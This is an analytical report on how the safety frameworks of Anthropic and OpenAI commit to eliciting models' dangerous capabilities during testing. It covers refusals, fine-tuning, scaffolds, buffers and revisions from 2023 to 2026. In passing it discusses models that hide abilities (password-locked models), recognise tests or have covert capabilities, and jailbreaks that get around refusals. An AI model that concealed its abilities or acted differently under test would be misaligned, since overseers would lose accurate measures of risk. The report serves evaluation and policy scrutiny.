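# Elicitation commitments in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

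## What elicitation is and what a promise about it can say

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. Three of the largest developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have published policies that tie these tests to safeguards. These policies, called safety frameworks, set out how each company tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them.

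The frameworks depend on tests, and a test records only what the testers managed to draw out of the model. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testing that falls short of this is called under-elicitation, and it makes the model look less capable than it is. All three companies have promised some effort at elicitation, and all have changed the wording over the years.

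### Why a failed test is weak evidence

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100 hacking tasks and has decided that a model able to solve 50 of them needs stronger safeguards. The testers first run the model as customers will get it. It refuses 80 tasks and solves a quarter of the other 20, for a score of 5. They then run a version that was not trained to refuse. It tries all 100 tasks and again solves a quarter, for a score of 25.

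Next the testers give this version a command line, a place to keep notes and a program that lets it work through many steps. Now it always solves 40 tasks, has a one-in-ten chance at each of 30 more, and never solves the last 30. It solves 43 tasks on average with one attempt at each, and about 60 with ten attempts at each if any success counts. With ten independent attempts, the chance of solving each of the 30 uncertain tasks at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which adds between 19 and 20 tasks on average to the 40 it always solves.

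| How the testers ran the model | Tasks solved out of 100 | Alarm at 50? |
|---|---|---|
| With refusals, as customers get it | 5 | No |
| Without refusals | 25 | No |
| Without refusals, with tools | 43 | No |
| Without refusals, with tools and ten attempts per task | about 60 | Yes |

The underlying abilities hardly differ from row to row. A developer that stopped before the last row would have reported only accurate numbers and still found no cause for alarm.

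Solving a task therefore shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers having found how to bring it out. Anthropic (2023) conceded in the first version of its framework that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. The weight a failure deserves depends on how hard the testers tried and on whether anyone outside the company is likely to try harder.

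METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave three reasons for measuring a model with some enhancement instead of as it stands. First, someone who steals the model, works for the developer or downloads an open release can modify it. Second, even if the developer keeps the model secure, many users of a widely released model can try prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, which is harder to do if the testers enhance the model.

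METR's guidelines excuse some of a model's failures but not others, depending on how easily someone could repair them. A refusal on ethical grounds is "spurious" because a little further training would probably remove it. A software bug that cuts off the task's instructions is also spurious. Testers should fix such failures or count the run as a success. Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept has no obvious repair, so it still counts as a failure once testers have made a good-faith effort on practice tasks. Some habits fall between these cases, such as checking each step very carefully, which may help a model on one task but make it run out of budget on another.

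Under this scheme, the gap between 5 and 25 in the invented case is a testing error. The gap between 25 and 60 is more debatable because it depends on which tools and how many attempts one thinks it fair to assume. METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation using the method.

Effort can also push a score too high. A model may have memorised the solutions in training, or the testers may have fitted their software too closely to the tasks. METR therefore has testers make their improvements on one set of tasks and take the score from another. It also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers cannot recover the ability, they know that their methods can miss abilities a model has.

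### The techniques a promise can name

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, divides enhancements made after a model's main training into changes to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and changes to how people use it. The type of change affects who could copy the technique. Changing the weights requires having a copy of them or access to a training service that the developer sells, while anyone with an account can write a better prompt, and many can build tools.

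Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights. In tests for dangerous capabilities, it serves two purposes that are easy to confuse. Testers can fine-tune a model on hacking exercises to make it better at hacking, or fine-tune it to stop refusing. The second usually costs much less, so a company that promises "fine-tuning" without stating the purpose may be committing to very little.

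A helpful-only model is one that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Testing one rules out refusals as an explanation for failure, but the model has had no extra training in the dangerous subject. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist of good testing practice, treats helpful-only access as the minimum a developer should give outside evaluators and good fine-tuning as a bonus.

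A scaffold, also called an agent harness, is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. METR's minimum is room for step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way of handling tasks too long for the model to take in at once. In a study from the same month as its guidelines, METR (2024) built a series of increasingly strong agents around GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with scaffolds ranging from a basic program to one with a full set of tools, and prepared 195 tasks for them. It left out the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, because a higher score could then have come from the base model rather than from the work done on it afterwards.

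Repeated attempts need no new software, but the scoring rule matters. In the invented case, the testers gave credit if any of ten attempts worked. Under best-of-N sampling, the model produces N answers and only the one picked by some scoring method counts. A perfect picker would give the same 60 points as before, and a random one would leave the score at 43. The fair rule depends on the danger being tested. A hacker sees at once whether a break-in has worked and can discard nine failures, but someone with ten different recipes for a pathogen may have no safe or cheap way to find out which is right.

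### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

The idea of a safety framework came from ARC Evals, the testing team of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. The team called such a framework a "responsible scaling policy". It became an independent organisation in December 2023 and is now called METR. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer uses such a policy to state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. The essay lists five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Elicitation is part of evaluation, but as defined in a footnote, "scaling" also includes elicitation, along with better tools, prompting and fine-tuning. A developer could therefore bring a model past a limit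 without training a new one.

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on September 19, 2023, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only seven of the twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contained a commitment on elicitation.

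The frameworks were voluntary. ARC Evals meant them as a first step that companies could take on their own, and expected voluntary commitments to fall short of containing the risks. Legislators have since used the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but it does not turn every older promise into a legal duty. Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

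The companies keep revising their safety frameworks. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as its current policy. Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

Each framework is based on capability thresholds, though the companies have their own names for them. A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards, such as being able to give people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon.

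| Company | Framework | Names for its capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | AI Safety Levels, each with its own capabilities (2023); Capability Thresholds (2025); capability or usage thresholds (2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High and Critical capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels; also Tracked Capability Levels (since April 2026) |

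The word "critical" has different meanings in the last two rows. OpenAI uses it for the higher of two levels, at which the company requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, names Astra as the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, "Critical Capability Level" is the ordinary term for a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the tracked levels for certain domains in a later addition to its announcement.

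Capability thresholds are described in words, but tests produce scores, so someone has to decide which score should count as a warning. A cautious developer chooses a score that a model would reach before it reaches the capability threshold. The gap between the warning score and the threshold is the safety buffer.

Anthropic's first policy expressed this distance in effective compute, which it defined as roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in technique. If a developer does three times as much arithmetic with methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the alarm and the threshold. A model that fell just short of triggering the alarm at one test could then be scaled up fourfold before the next without reaching the threshold.

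The calculation assumes that the first test measured the model correctly. Suppose weak elicitation hid ability worth a doubling of effective compute. The model would then start at twice the measured level, and fourfold growth before the next test would take it to eight times that level, past the sixfold mark. A buffer can absorb some under-elicitation, but only if the developer has a fair idea of how much there is.

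### Seven questions to put to a clause

Two companies can both promise to bring out a model's full capabilities and owe very different amounts of work. Seven questions separate them.

1. Which technique does the clause name? A company that promises "strong elicitation" could stop at careful prompting. One that promises to test a helpful-only model has to have such a model.

2. Is the verb "will", "aim", "consider" or "may"? A company that "will" fine-tune breaks its word if it does not. One that "aims" to fine-tune can fall short and still have kept faith. "Consider" obliges it to think the matter over, and "may" obliges it to nothing.

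3. Is there a number? It could be a share of the training cost, a count of attempts or an interval between tests. Outsiders can check a number most easily, though a fixed amount of effort may come to look small as the techniques get cheaper.

4. Whose effort is the yardstick? A company can measure itself against the best techniques it knows. It can also adopt a realistic-attacker standard, a promise to match the elicitation effort that a plausible attacker could make, instead of naming a fixed amount. Much then depends on the attacker it has in mind. A thief with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, while a customer with a chat window can mostly only write prompts.

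5. What triggers the test? A new model might do so, or a given rise in effective compute, or the passing of some months. If only new models trigger tests, the company can miss what a better scaffold does for an old one.

6. Must the company disclose its method? METR would have evaluators explain why each imperfect run failed and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. The usual place for such details is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. If the card gives only a score, its readers cannot tell a 5 that reflects refusals from a 5 that reflects inability.

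7. What follows if the company does not do it? It might have to test again, delay a release or tell its board. Anthropic's first policy went as far as a halt to sales to new customers if a released model turned out to be under-elicited. Many promises have no stated consequence.

These questions also give a way to describe revisions. A company has tightened a clause if the new answers require it to do more, and loosened it if they require less. Tightening can take the form of a firmer verb, a stronger technique, a more capable attacker as the standard, an earlier trigger, fuller disclosure or a real consequence. A clause has become vaguer if its wording makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept its promise, usually because a number or a named technique has gone. If a revision strengthens the clause on one question and weakens it on another, the changes need separate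 entries, because there is no common scale for weighing a lost number against a firmer verb.

A promise can become vaguer, and so harder to check, without becoming looser, or easier to keep, although deleting a number often does both. Suppose a company first promises ten attempts at each task, and later promises as many attempts as a well-funded criminal group could make. Without a number, the new promise is harder to check, but if such a group could make thousands of attempts, it requires far more work. Conversely, a company that replaces "the best techniques we know" with "at least three attempts" has made its promise easier to check and much easier to keep. Under the realistic-attacker standard, the developer also usually estimates what an attacker could do, so a low estimate weakens the promise without any change to the text.

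## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a stated share of training cost to no stated method

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In version 1.0, it specified a share of training cost to spend on elicitation and listed the techniques to use. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, it replaced the share with a standard based on a hypothetical attacker. Since version 3.0, it has committed to neither standard.

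### Version 1.0: one per cent of the training cost

In its first policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 would require much tighter security and stronger protections against misuse. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

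A model also counted as ASL-3 if it could reach this capability after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was therefore just under $1 million. The further work meant "the best capabilities elicitation techniques we are aware of", including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and skilled prompting.

The 1% of training cost was part of Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model, not a promise to spend that amount on testing. Anthropic's commitment on how to test whether its own model met the definition was less exact. It wrote that it was important to use techniques close to its best, so as not to underestimate what someone who stole the model could do with it. Testers could have done this, stopped after spending a tenth of the 1%, and still not known whether the model met the definition. A year later Anthropic described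 the old rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation", which sounds like a budget and replaces cost with compute.

Anthropic judged that anyone with 1% of a model's training cost to spend could almost certainly fine-tune away its harmlessness training. Refusing dangerous requests therefore did not exempt a model from ASL-3, because the level described the model's underlying knowledge and abilities. Anthropic would consider refusals later, when deciding whether to release an ASL-3 model. World-class experts would then attack the model with its safeguards switched on, for at least many dozens of hours in each subject, and the model would pass only if they failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

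Outsiders could not check the number without knowing the costs of training and elicitation, and Anthropic did not commit to publishing either. It promised to share evaluation results after release "where possible". People inside the company were better placed to check it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, had to report to the board every quarter and point out any deficiencies.

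### The sixfold buffer in numbers

Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

In an example of how the buffer was meant to work, the alarm is set at 100 units of effective compute and the real threshold is 600. A model tested at 99 units does not trigger the alarm, so training continues until the next test is due at 396 units. That test triggers the alarm, and Anthropic has to pause training unless the ASL-3 security measures are ready. The model's effective compute can still grow by about half before it reaches the threshold.

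The remaining factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) is the scheme's only margin. Anthropic wanted the buffer to be larger than the test interval so that training could continue during testing, but the margin must also cover any improvement in techniques since the last test and any capabilities the testers failed to elicit.

In the next version of the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training had been worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, three months of improvements would multiply effective compute by about 1.32 and take the model in the example from 396 to about 521. Six months would multiply it by about 1.73 and take the model to about 686, well past the threshold. On these numbers, a three-month interval fits inside a sixfold buffer and a six-month interval does not, though the threefold figure is a rough guess and the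 calculation mixes numbers from two versions. Even the three-month interval leaves only about 15% for abilities that the testers missed.

Anthropic allowed testers to begin with a simple test, such as multiple choice, and skip the thorough evaluation if the model did badly. This saves effort, but it makes the result depend on how well testers elicited the model's capabilities on the simple test. During a training run, Anthropic would do only part of the fine-tuning before testing, because the full process can be slow and expensive. It relied on the buffer to account for the difference, and said it might move to full fine-tuning at higher safety levels.

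The policy set out in unusual detail what Anthropic would do if it had underestimated a model's capabilities. If a model turned out to have passed ASL-3 during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leadership would decide whether the danger was great enough to delete them. If a released model proved to be under-elicited, the company would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. After an emergency, it would conduct a detailed post-mortem and change its policy. Anthropic expected that the buffer provided by the factor of 1.5 would make it unnecessary to withdraw a released model in most cases.

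### The instructions for testing autonomy

An appendix to version 1.0, on whether a model can act on its own, contains the most concrete elicitation instructions in any version of the policy. It lists five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. They include adding a feature to a piece of web software and training a hidden behaviour into a small open model.

Anthropic wrote that testers should first fine-tune the model to be good at using a computer, using similar tasks but not the test tasks themselves, and to be as helpful as possible so that it would not refuse. Each attempt could use up to about $1,000 of computing, which Anthropic took to be the price of eight hours of an expert's work. Testers should raise this budget to allow for known improvements that nobody had built yet. With ten attempts at each of five tasks, a full round would cost at most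 about $50,000.

A person would then read the records of the runs and summarise why the model had failed. If it kept giving up early or getting stuck in loops, the testers might adjust the scaffold or the training and try again. METR later recommended a similar process in its guidelines, where it called such failures "spurious".

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time until it succeeds far more often. The rule would still miss some of these models. As in the invented hacking case, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of passing any given task. To reach the threshold, a model had to pass at least half the tasks, which means three of the five. A model with a 10% success rate on all five would do so about 77% of the time.

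Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders, and most of the instructions used "should" where the testing schedule used "will". For biological weapons and hacking, Anthropic had only a plan to identify the threats, then the relevant capabilities, then the tests. The strongest elicitation language therefore applied to the ability to act autonomously, while for misuse Anthropic expressed only a general wish to use techniques close to the best.

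### Version 2.0: what a realistic attacker could do

Under version 1.0 of the policy, a model stayed at ASL-2 until its score on a test crossed a set level. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, instead required Anthropic to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. If Anthropic could not make that argument, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. Weak evidence now counted against release under the old safeguards, which on paper made the policy considerably stricter.

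The argument had four parts: a survey of the likely threats, the evaluations, elicitation, and an informal forecast of how far scores would rise before the next round. The part headed "Elicitation" is four sentences long, and the strength of the company's commitment varies widely from one sentence to the next.

The first requirement was the most demanding. Anthropic had to demonstrate that its researchers "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model" on the relevant tasks when they had enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers". This realistic-attacker standard required Anthropic to prove a negative. But the word "extrapolate" made it considerably easier to meet, because the researchers could put in less effort than an attacker would and estimate the rest. "Sufficiently useful" is also a matter of judgement.

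Anthropic did not define a realistic attacker there, but a footnote earlier in the same part of the policy gives some indication. It describes widely accessible techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic added that it was allowing for the possibility that customers would modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, and that someone would steal the model in the months after the test. It acknowledged that such future effects are very hard to estimate.

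The new version also said that Anthropic should test models "without safety mechanisms" that could hide the abilities in question, such as harmlessness training, because models can be stolen or jailbroken (prompted in ways that get around their refusals). In effect this means testing a helpful-only model, although Anthropic did not use the term. The rule covered every threshold, whereas the 2023 version had a general rule that "proper effort" must go into avoiding false results caused by refusals, and spelled out how only in its autonomy appendix.

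The third sentence makes the weakest commitment, that Anthropic "will also consider the possible performance increase" from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Version 1.0 had included these techniques in its definition of a dangerous model. Anthropic could now meet its commitment by writing down an estimate of their effect, without building a scaffold or training anything.

Finally, as a minimum, Anthropic "will perform basic finetuning" so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses less. This is a firm commitment, but none of this training makes a model better at biology or hacking. It also leaves out the training on similar tasks that Anthropic planned in 2023 for its autonomy tests. By the standards of *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, the minimum amounts to helpful-only access without the bonus of good fine-tuning.

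For the invented model with 100 hacking tasks, the result depends heavily on the opening sentence. Basic fine-tuning against refusals raises the model's score from 5 to 25. Training it to use tools would raise the score further, perhaps towards 43 if the testers also gave it a good scaffold. A company that did the minimum and only considered the rest would not trigger the alarm, which is set at 50. Repeated attempts, which raised the score to about 60, are not mentioned in the criterion. Anthropic would have to count them only because its researchers had to extrapolate to what a realistic hacker could do, and such a hacker would obviously try more than once.

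Two related requirements also help with elicitation. Under the heading of evaluations, Anthropic had to explain the reasons for its test results and check during testing that they reflected the model's abilities rather than a fault in the test design, which comes close to a duty to look for spurious failures. Its forecasts had to cover improvements in elicitation as well as further training.

### Why Anthropic dropped the numbers

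In the changelog, Anthropic gave a separate reason for each number it changed. It removed the 1% figure because it had found that "specific methodologies may become outdated" as research moves on. It removed the sixfold buffer because, it wrote, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say with confidence how large the gap should be, although a precise buffer was still something to aim for. It extended the three-month interval to six months because, it said, the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

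The 1% clause referred to the best techniques known at any given time, so the argument about outdated methods applies poorly to it. The argument better fits the appendix, whose five tasks and $1,000 budget could become outdated. A better objection to the 1%, which Anthropic did not make, is that what a criminal group can afford does not depend on what the developer spent on training. On this view, a realistic attacker is a more sensible benchmark than a share of training cost, but nobody can measure effort against it without first deciding who the attacker is.

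Anthropic was candid about why it gave up the buffer, and the sixfold figure had only ever been an aim. But not knowing how large a margin is needed is normally a reason to keep a generous one. Only a footnote remained in version 2.0, under which the Responsible Scaling Officer "may" limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model is just barely below a threshold.

The case for longer intervals is the most persuasive of the three. A rushed test is likely to elicit less capability than a careful one, and Anthropic had by then admitted to some shortfalls in its testing (described in a later section). Fewer tests done well could easily catch more than many done badly. But Anthropic removed the buffer when it lengthened the interval, and the arithmetic above suggests that the old buffer could not have covered six months of progress anyway. Anthropic had no measure for the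 effect of better prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning, so it counted the months over which they accumulated. It did not have to test again until there had been six months of such improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

The revision also removed the clause on released models that turn out to be under-elicited. Version 2.0 had a general rule that if any model lacked the ASL-3 safeguards it needed, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk with interim measures and, if those failed, replace the model with a less capable one. This rule is arguably stricter than a halt on new sales, but the policy no longer treats weak elicitation as a failure that needs its own investigation.

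Anthropic's changelog entry overstated what the new policy required. In it, Anthropic summarized the standard as a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", but the criterion in the policy uses "extrapolate" and "consider" instead of "match".

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: the same words with different attackers

The elicitation criterion has the same wording in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) of Anthropic's policy, but the set of people it refers to changed.

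In version 2.1, Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme with expert teams. Such a programme can fine-tune a model, write its own software and hire people who know how to prompt. The policy's wording about realistic attackers had not changed, but it therefore required more elicitation work for this threshold than for the older one, which concerned people with a basic technical education. The overall test was still whether a model might reach a threshold through "widely accessible" techniques, which Anthropic still defined as those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information. A state programme is not obviously bound by that limit, and Anthropic did not explain how the limit fitted with the new threshold.

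In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic argued in the changelog that the danger at the lower weapons threshold came from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on every kind of request than through theft.

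Someone who uses a jailbreak can write prompts and build tools but cannot retrain the weights. If testers assumed that a realistic attacker was limited in this way, fine-tuning for skill would matter less than it did in 2023, when Anthropic justified strong elicitation by the risk of theft. Anthropic did not draw this conclusion, and it kept its instruction to assume that theft is possible. But it could have changed how much elicitation it thought necessary without changing the criterion, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

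### Versions 3.0 to 3.4: "significant effort"

Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the procedure for assessing capabilities, including the elicitation criterion, the reference to realistic attackers, the requirement to do at least basic fine-tuning, and the rule that Anthropic would strengthen safeguards if it failed to make the safety argument.

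The policy's closest equivalent to an elicitation commitment is now a general principle for Anthropic's risk reports. Under it, Anthropic "will put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing what it finds. The sentence is the same in version 3.4. The word "elicitation" appears once in that version, in the changelog entry on how version 2.0 removed the 1% figure.

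The four updates in between did not change this. According to the changelog, Anthropic used them to revise the thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of weapons, to give an outside body more say over external reviews, and to adjust what its reports cover and who may read them in full. Anthropic also publishes a marked-up comparison for each update on its policy page.

The promise of "significant effort" is firmly worded but specifies very little. It would be hard for an outsider to show that Anthropic had broken it unless the company had done almost no testing. The aim of the work has also changed. Under version 2.0, researchers had to show that a capable attacker could not get dangerous help from the model, and stronger safeguards were required if doubt remained. Under version 3.0, they investigate the case for risk, and an inconclusive result does not automatically lead to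 any action.

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools, prompting | Testing without safety training; basic fine-tuning as a minimum; scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting to "consider" | None named |
| Numbers for effort | Under 1% of training cost; for autonomy, ten attempts at up to about $1,000 each | None | None |
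| Yardstick | The best techniques Anthropic knows | A realistic attacker | "Significant effort" |
| When tests fall due | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months | No rule for tests; a report every three to six months |
| If elicitation falls short | No new customers; check of existing uses | Stronger safeguards if Anthropic cannot make its case | Nothing stated |

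Elsewhere, the policy still describes an attacker, and more precisely than version 2.0 did. Since version 3.3, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons has described a well-resourced team that uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. In a footnote, Anthropic gave the example of a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top universities. Testers could use this description as a standard and try to do with the model whatever such a team would do. But Anthropic uses the team to define the danger and has not promised that its testers will work as hard as the team would.

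Anthropic deals with legal requirements separately from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy's lack of an elicitation clause does not rule out a commitment made elsewhere for legal purposes.

### What Risk Reports and outside reviewers add

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months instead of following set testing procedures. In each report, it must describe how it identifies, evaluates and mitigates catastrophic risks, and give the results of its capability evaluations for each model covered. It must also state whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly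 greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research.

This is an improvement for elicitation in one respect. Anthropic must explain how it evaluates the risks of every model then publicly available, whereas version 1.0 required only results. Readers can compare successive reports to see whether an older model was retested with newer tools. But Anthropic does not have to retest older models, and as long as it gives some account of its methods, it does not have to say how much fine-tuning it did or how many attempts it allowed.

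Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than sixty pages to a single threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being caught, and spends about nine pages on it. Among the limitations it lists later are that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. In either case the tests would have given too favourable a picture. Under version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic had to publish only summaries of its capability reports, so this discussion goes beyond the old requirement. However, Anthropic chose this level of detail, and a much thinner report could also satisfy the current policy.

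The policy also introduces external review. Anthropic must obtain a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research (a later section discusses how the company judges this) and the published version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

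The rules for choosing reviewers are sensible. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, must not depend entirely on the company and its peers for their success, and must know how evaluations can mislead. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound. They can object that Anthropic used a poor scaffold or too little fine-tuning if the report contains those details, but the policy gives them no right to access the model or test it with a better scaffold.

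Anthropic has also kept a yearly third-party review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Under version 2.0, the reviewer could have checked whether the company had tested models without harmlessness training, but the policy no longer contains an elicitation procedure to check.

### Whether the reasons for the rewrite apply to elicitation

Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on many developers. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

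This is a serious argument about pauses and very expensive security, but it has little to do with elicitation. Testing a version of a model without refusals takes some staff time and computing power, and may delay a release by a few weeks if the tests go slowly. It does not put a company's competitors in the lead. Under version 2.0, the main burden was what a bad result might require, and Anthropic could have loosened those requirements while keeping its promise about how to test.

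Anthropic's second, more relevant reason was that AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to ask for a strong argument and leave open how developers make it. The company acknowledged that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may therefore be very different from another's. But the criterion it deleted was not highly specific. No foreseeable change in evaluation science would have made it wrong to test models without harmlessness training, or to ask what a realistic attacker could achieve. Neither of Anthropic's reasons explains why it deleted those two sentences.

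Anthropic's policy leaves out one argument for the change. Elicitation matters most when a test result decides whether safeguards are applied. For the lower weapons threshold, the company already applies its ASL-3 protections and promises to maintain or improve them, so a poorly elicited test of that ability can no longer lead to weaker protection. This argument does not apply to automated research, where crossing the threshold still has consequences, including a possible external review. An under-elicited test there could still mean that a required step never happens.

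Williams and Freund, who assessed the rewrite for the research organisation GovAI, concluded that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. Their judgement is about the rewrite as a whole and has less force for elicitation, because it depends on the promise being one that the company could not or would not keep, and Anthropic could easily have done a minimum of basic fine-tuning. If the difficulty was the realistic-attacker standard, which is much more open-ended, the honest course would have been to say so and keep the minimum.

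Williams and Freund also consider the Risk Reports valuable for transparency, but note that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This is a greater weakness for elicitation than for most of what the reports cover. Many statements about security or monitoring describe things that an auditor could in principle inspect, but a statement that a model lacks some ability depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic decides how hard to try, judges whether that was enough and writes the account. Williams and Freund are also concerned that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Those developers can now point out that Anthropic, which made the first and most detailed commitment on elicitation, has dropped it.

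## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: from fine-tuned worst cases to the effort an attacker could make

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, three months after Anthropic published its policy. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test models that it had fine-tuned for misuse. In version 2, which replaced the beta in April 2025, OpenAI aimed to approximate what a plausible attacker could get out of a model, and its only example of when to fine-tune was a model whose weights it would release. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December.

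### The beta: a worst case for each danger

The beta covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to rate each model from low to critical on each risk, once without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and once with them ("post-mitigation"). OpenAI would release a model only if its post-mitigation ratings were medium or lower. The pre-mitigation ratings determined how closely the company had to guard the model against theft.

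In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI's most specific elicitation promise was that the pre-mitigation rating would reflect the "worst known case" in each field, meaning a model "specifically tailored" to it. Testers would use base models (usually, models that have had only their initial training) with strong prompts written for the purpose. They would also test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse", with no mitigations in place.

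This promise covers both purposes of fine-tuning, because the tested model would have no safeguards and extra training in the dangerous skill. Under the beta, the testers in the hypothetical hacking case would also have had to train the model to hack.

OpenAI wrote, when explaining why it divided risks into categories, that fine-tuning, tailored prompts or "language model programs" (roughly, scaffolds) "may better elicit model capabilities along a particular risk category". It would therefore test models enhanced in these ways to make sure it covered the worst case it knew of. Abilities in different fields may also improve at different rates. Testing a model trained on hacking exercises reveals little about its abilities in biology, so each risk category needs its own test model.

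The word "known" limits the promise to techniques OpenAI was aware of, much as Anthropic had limited its own to the best techniques it knew. OpenAI did not specify how much fine-tuning to do, so a brief run on a small set of examples would have kept the promise as written. Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model at least included a share of training cost. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that a company could remove the value of safety requirements by treating them as boxes to tick, and a promise to fine-tune by an unstated amount could be treated that way.

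Outside checks could have made up for some of this. OpenAI wrote that qualified independent third parties would audit its tests by reproducing the findings or reviewing the method. An auditor reviewing the method could have objected to weak fine-tuning. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company staff, would decide how often audits took place, though OpenAI's leadership or board could also ask for one.

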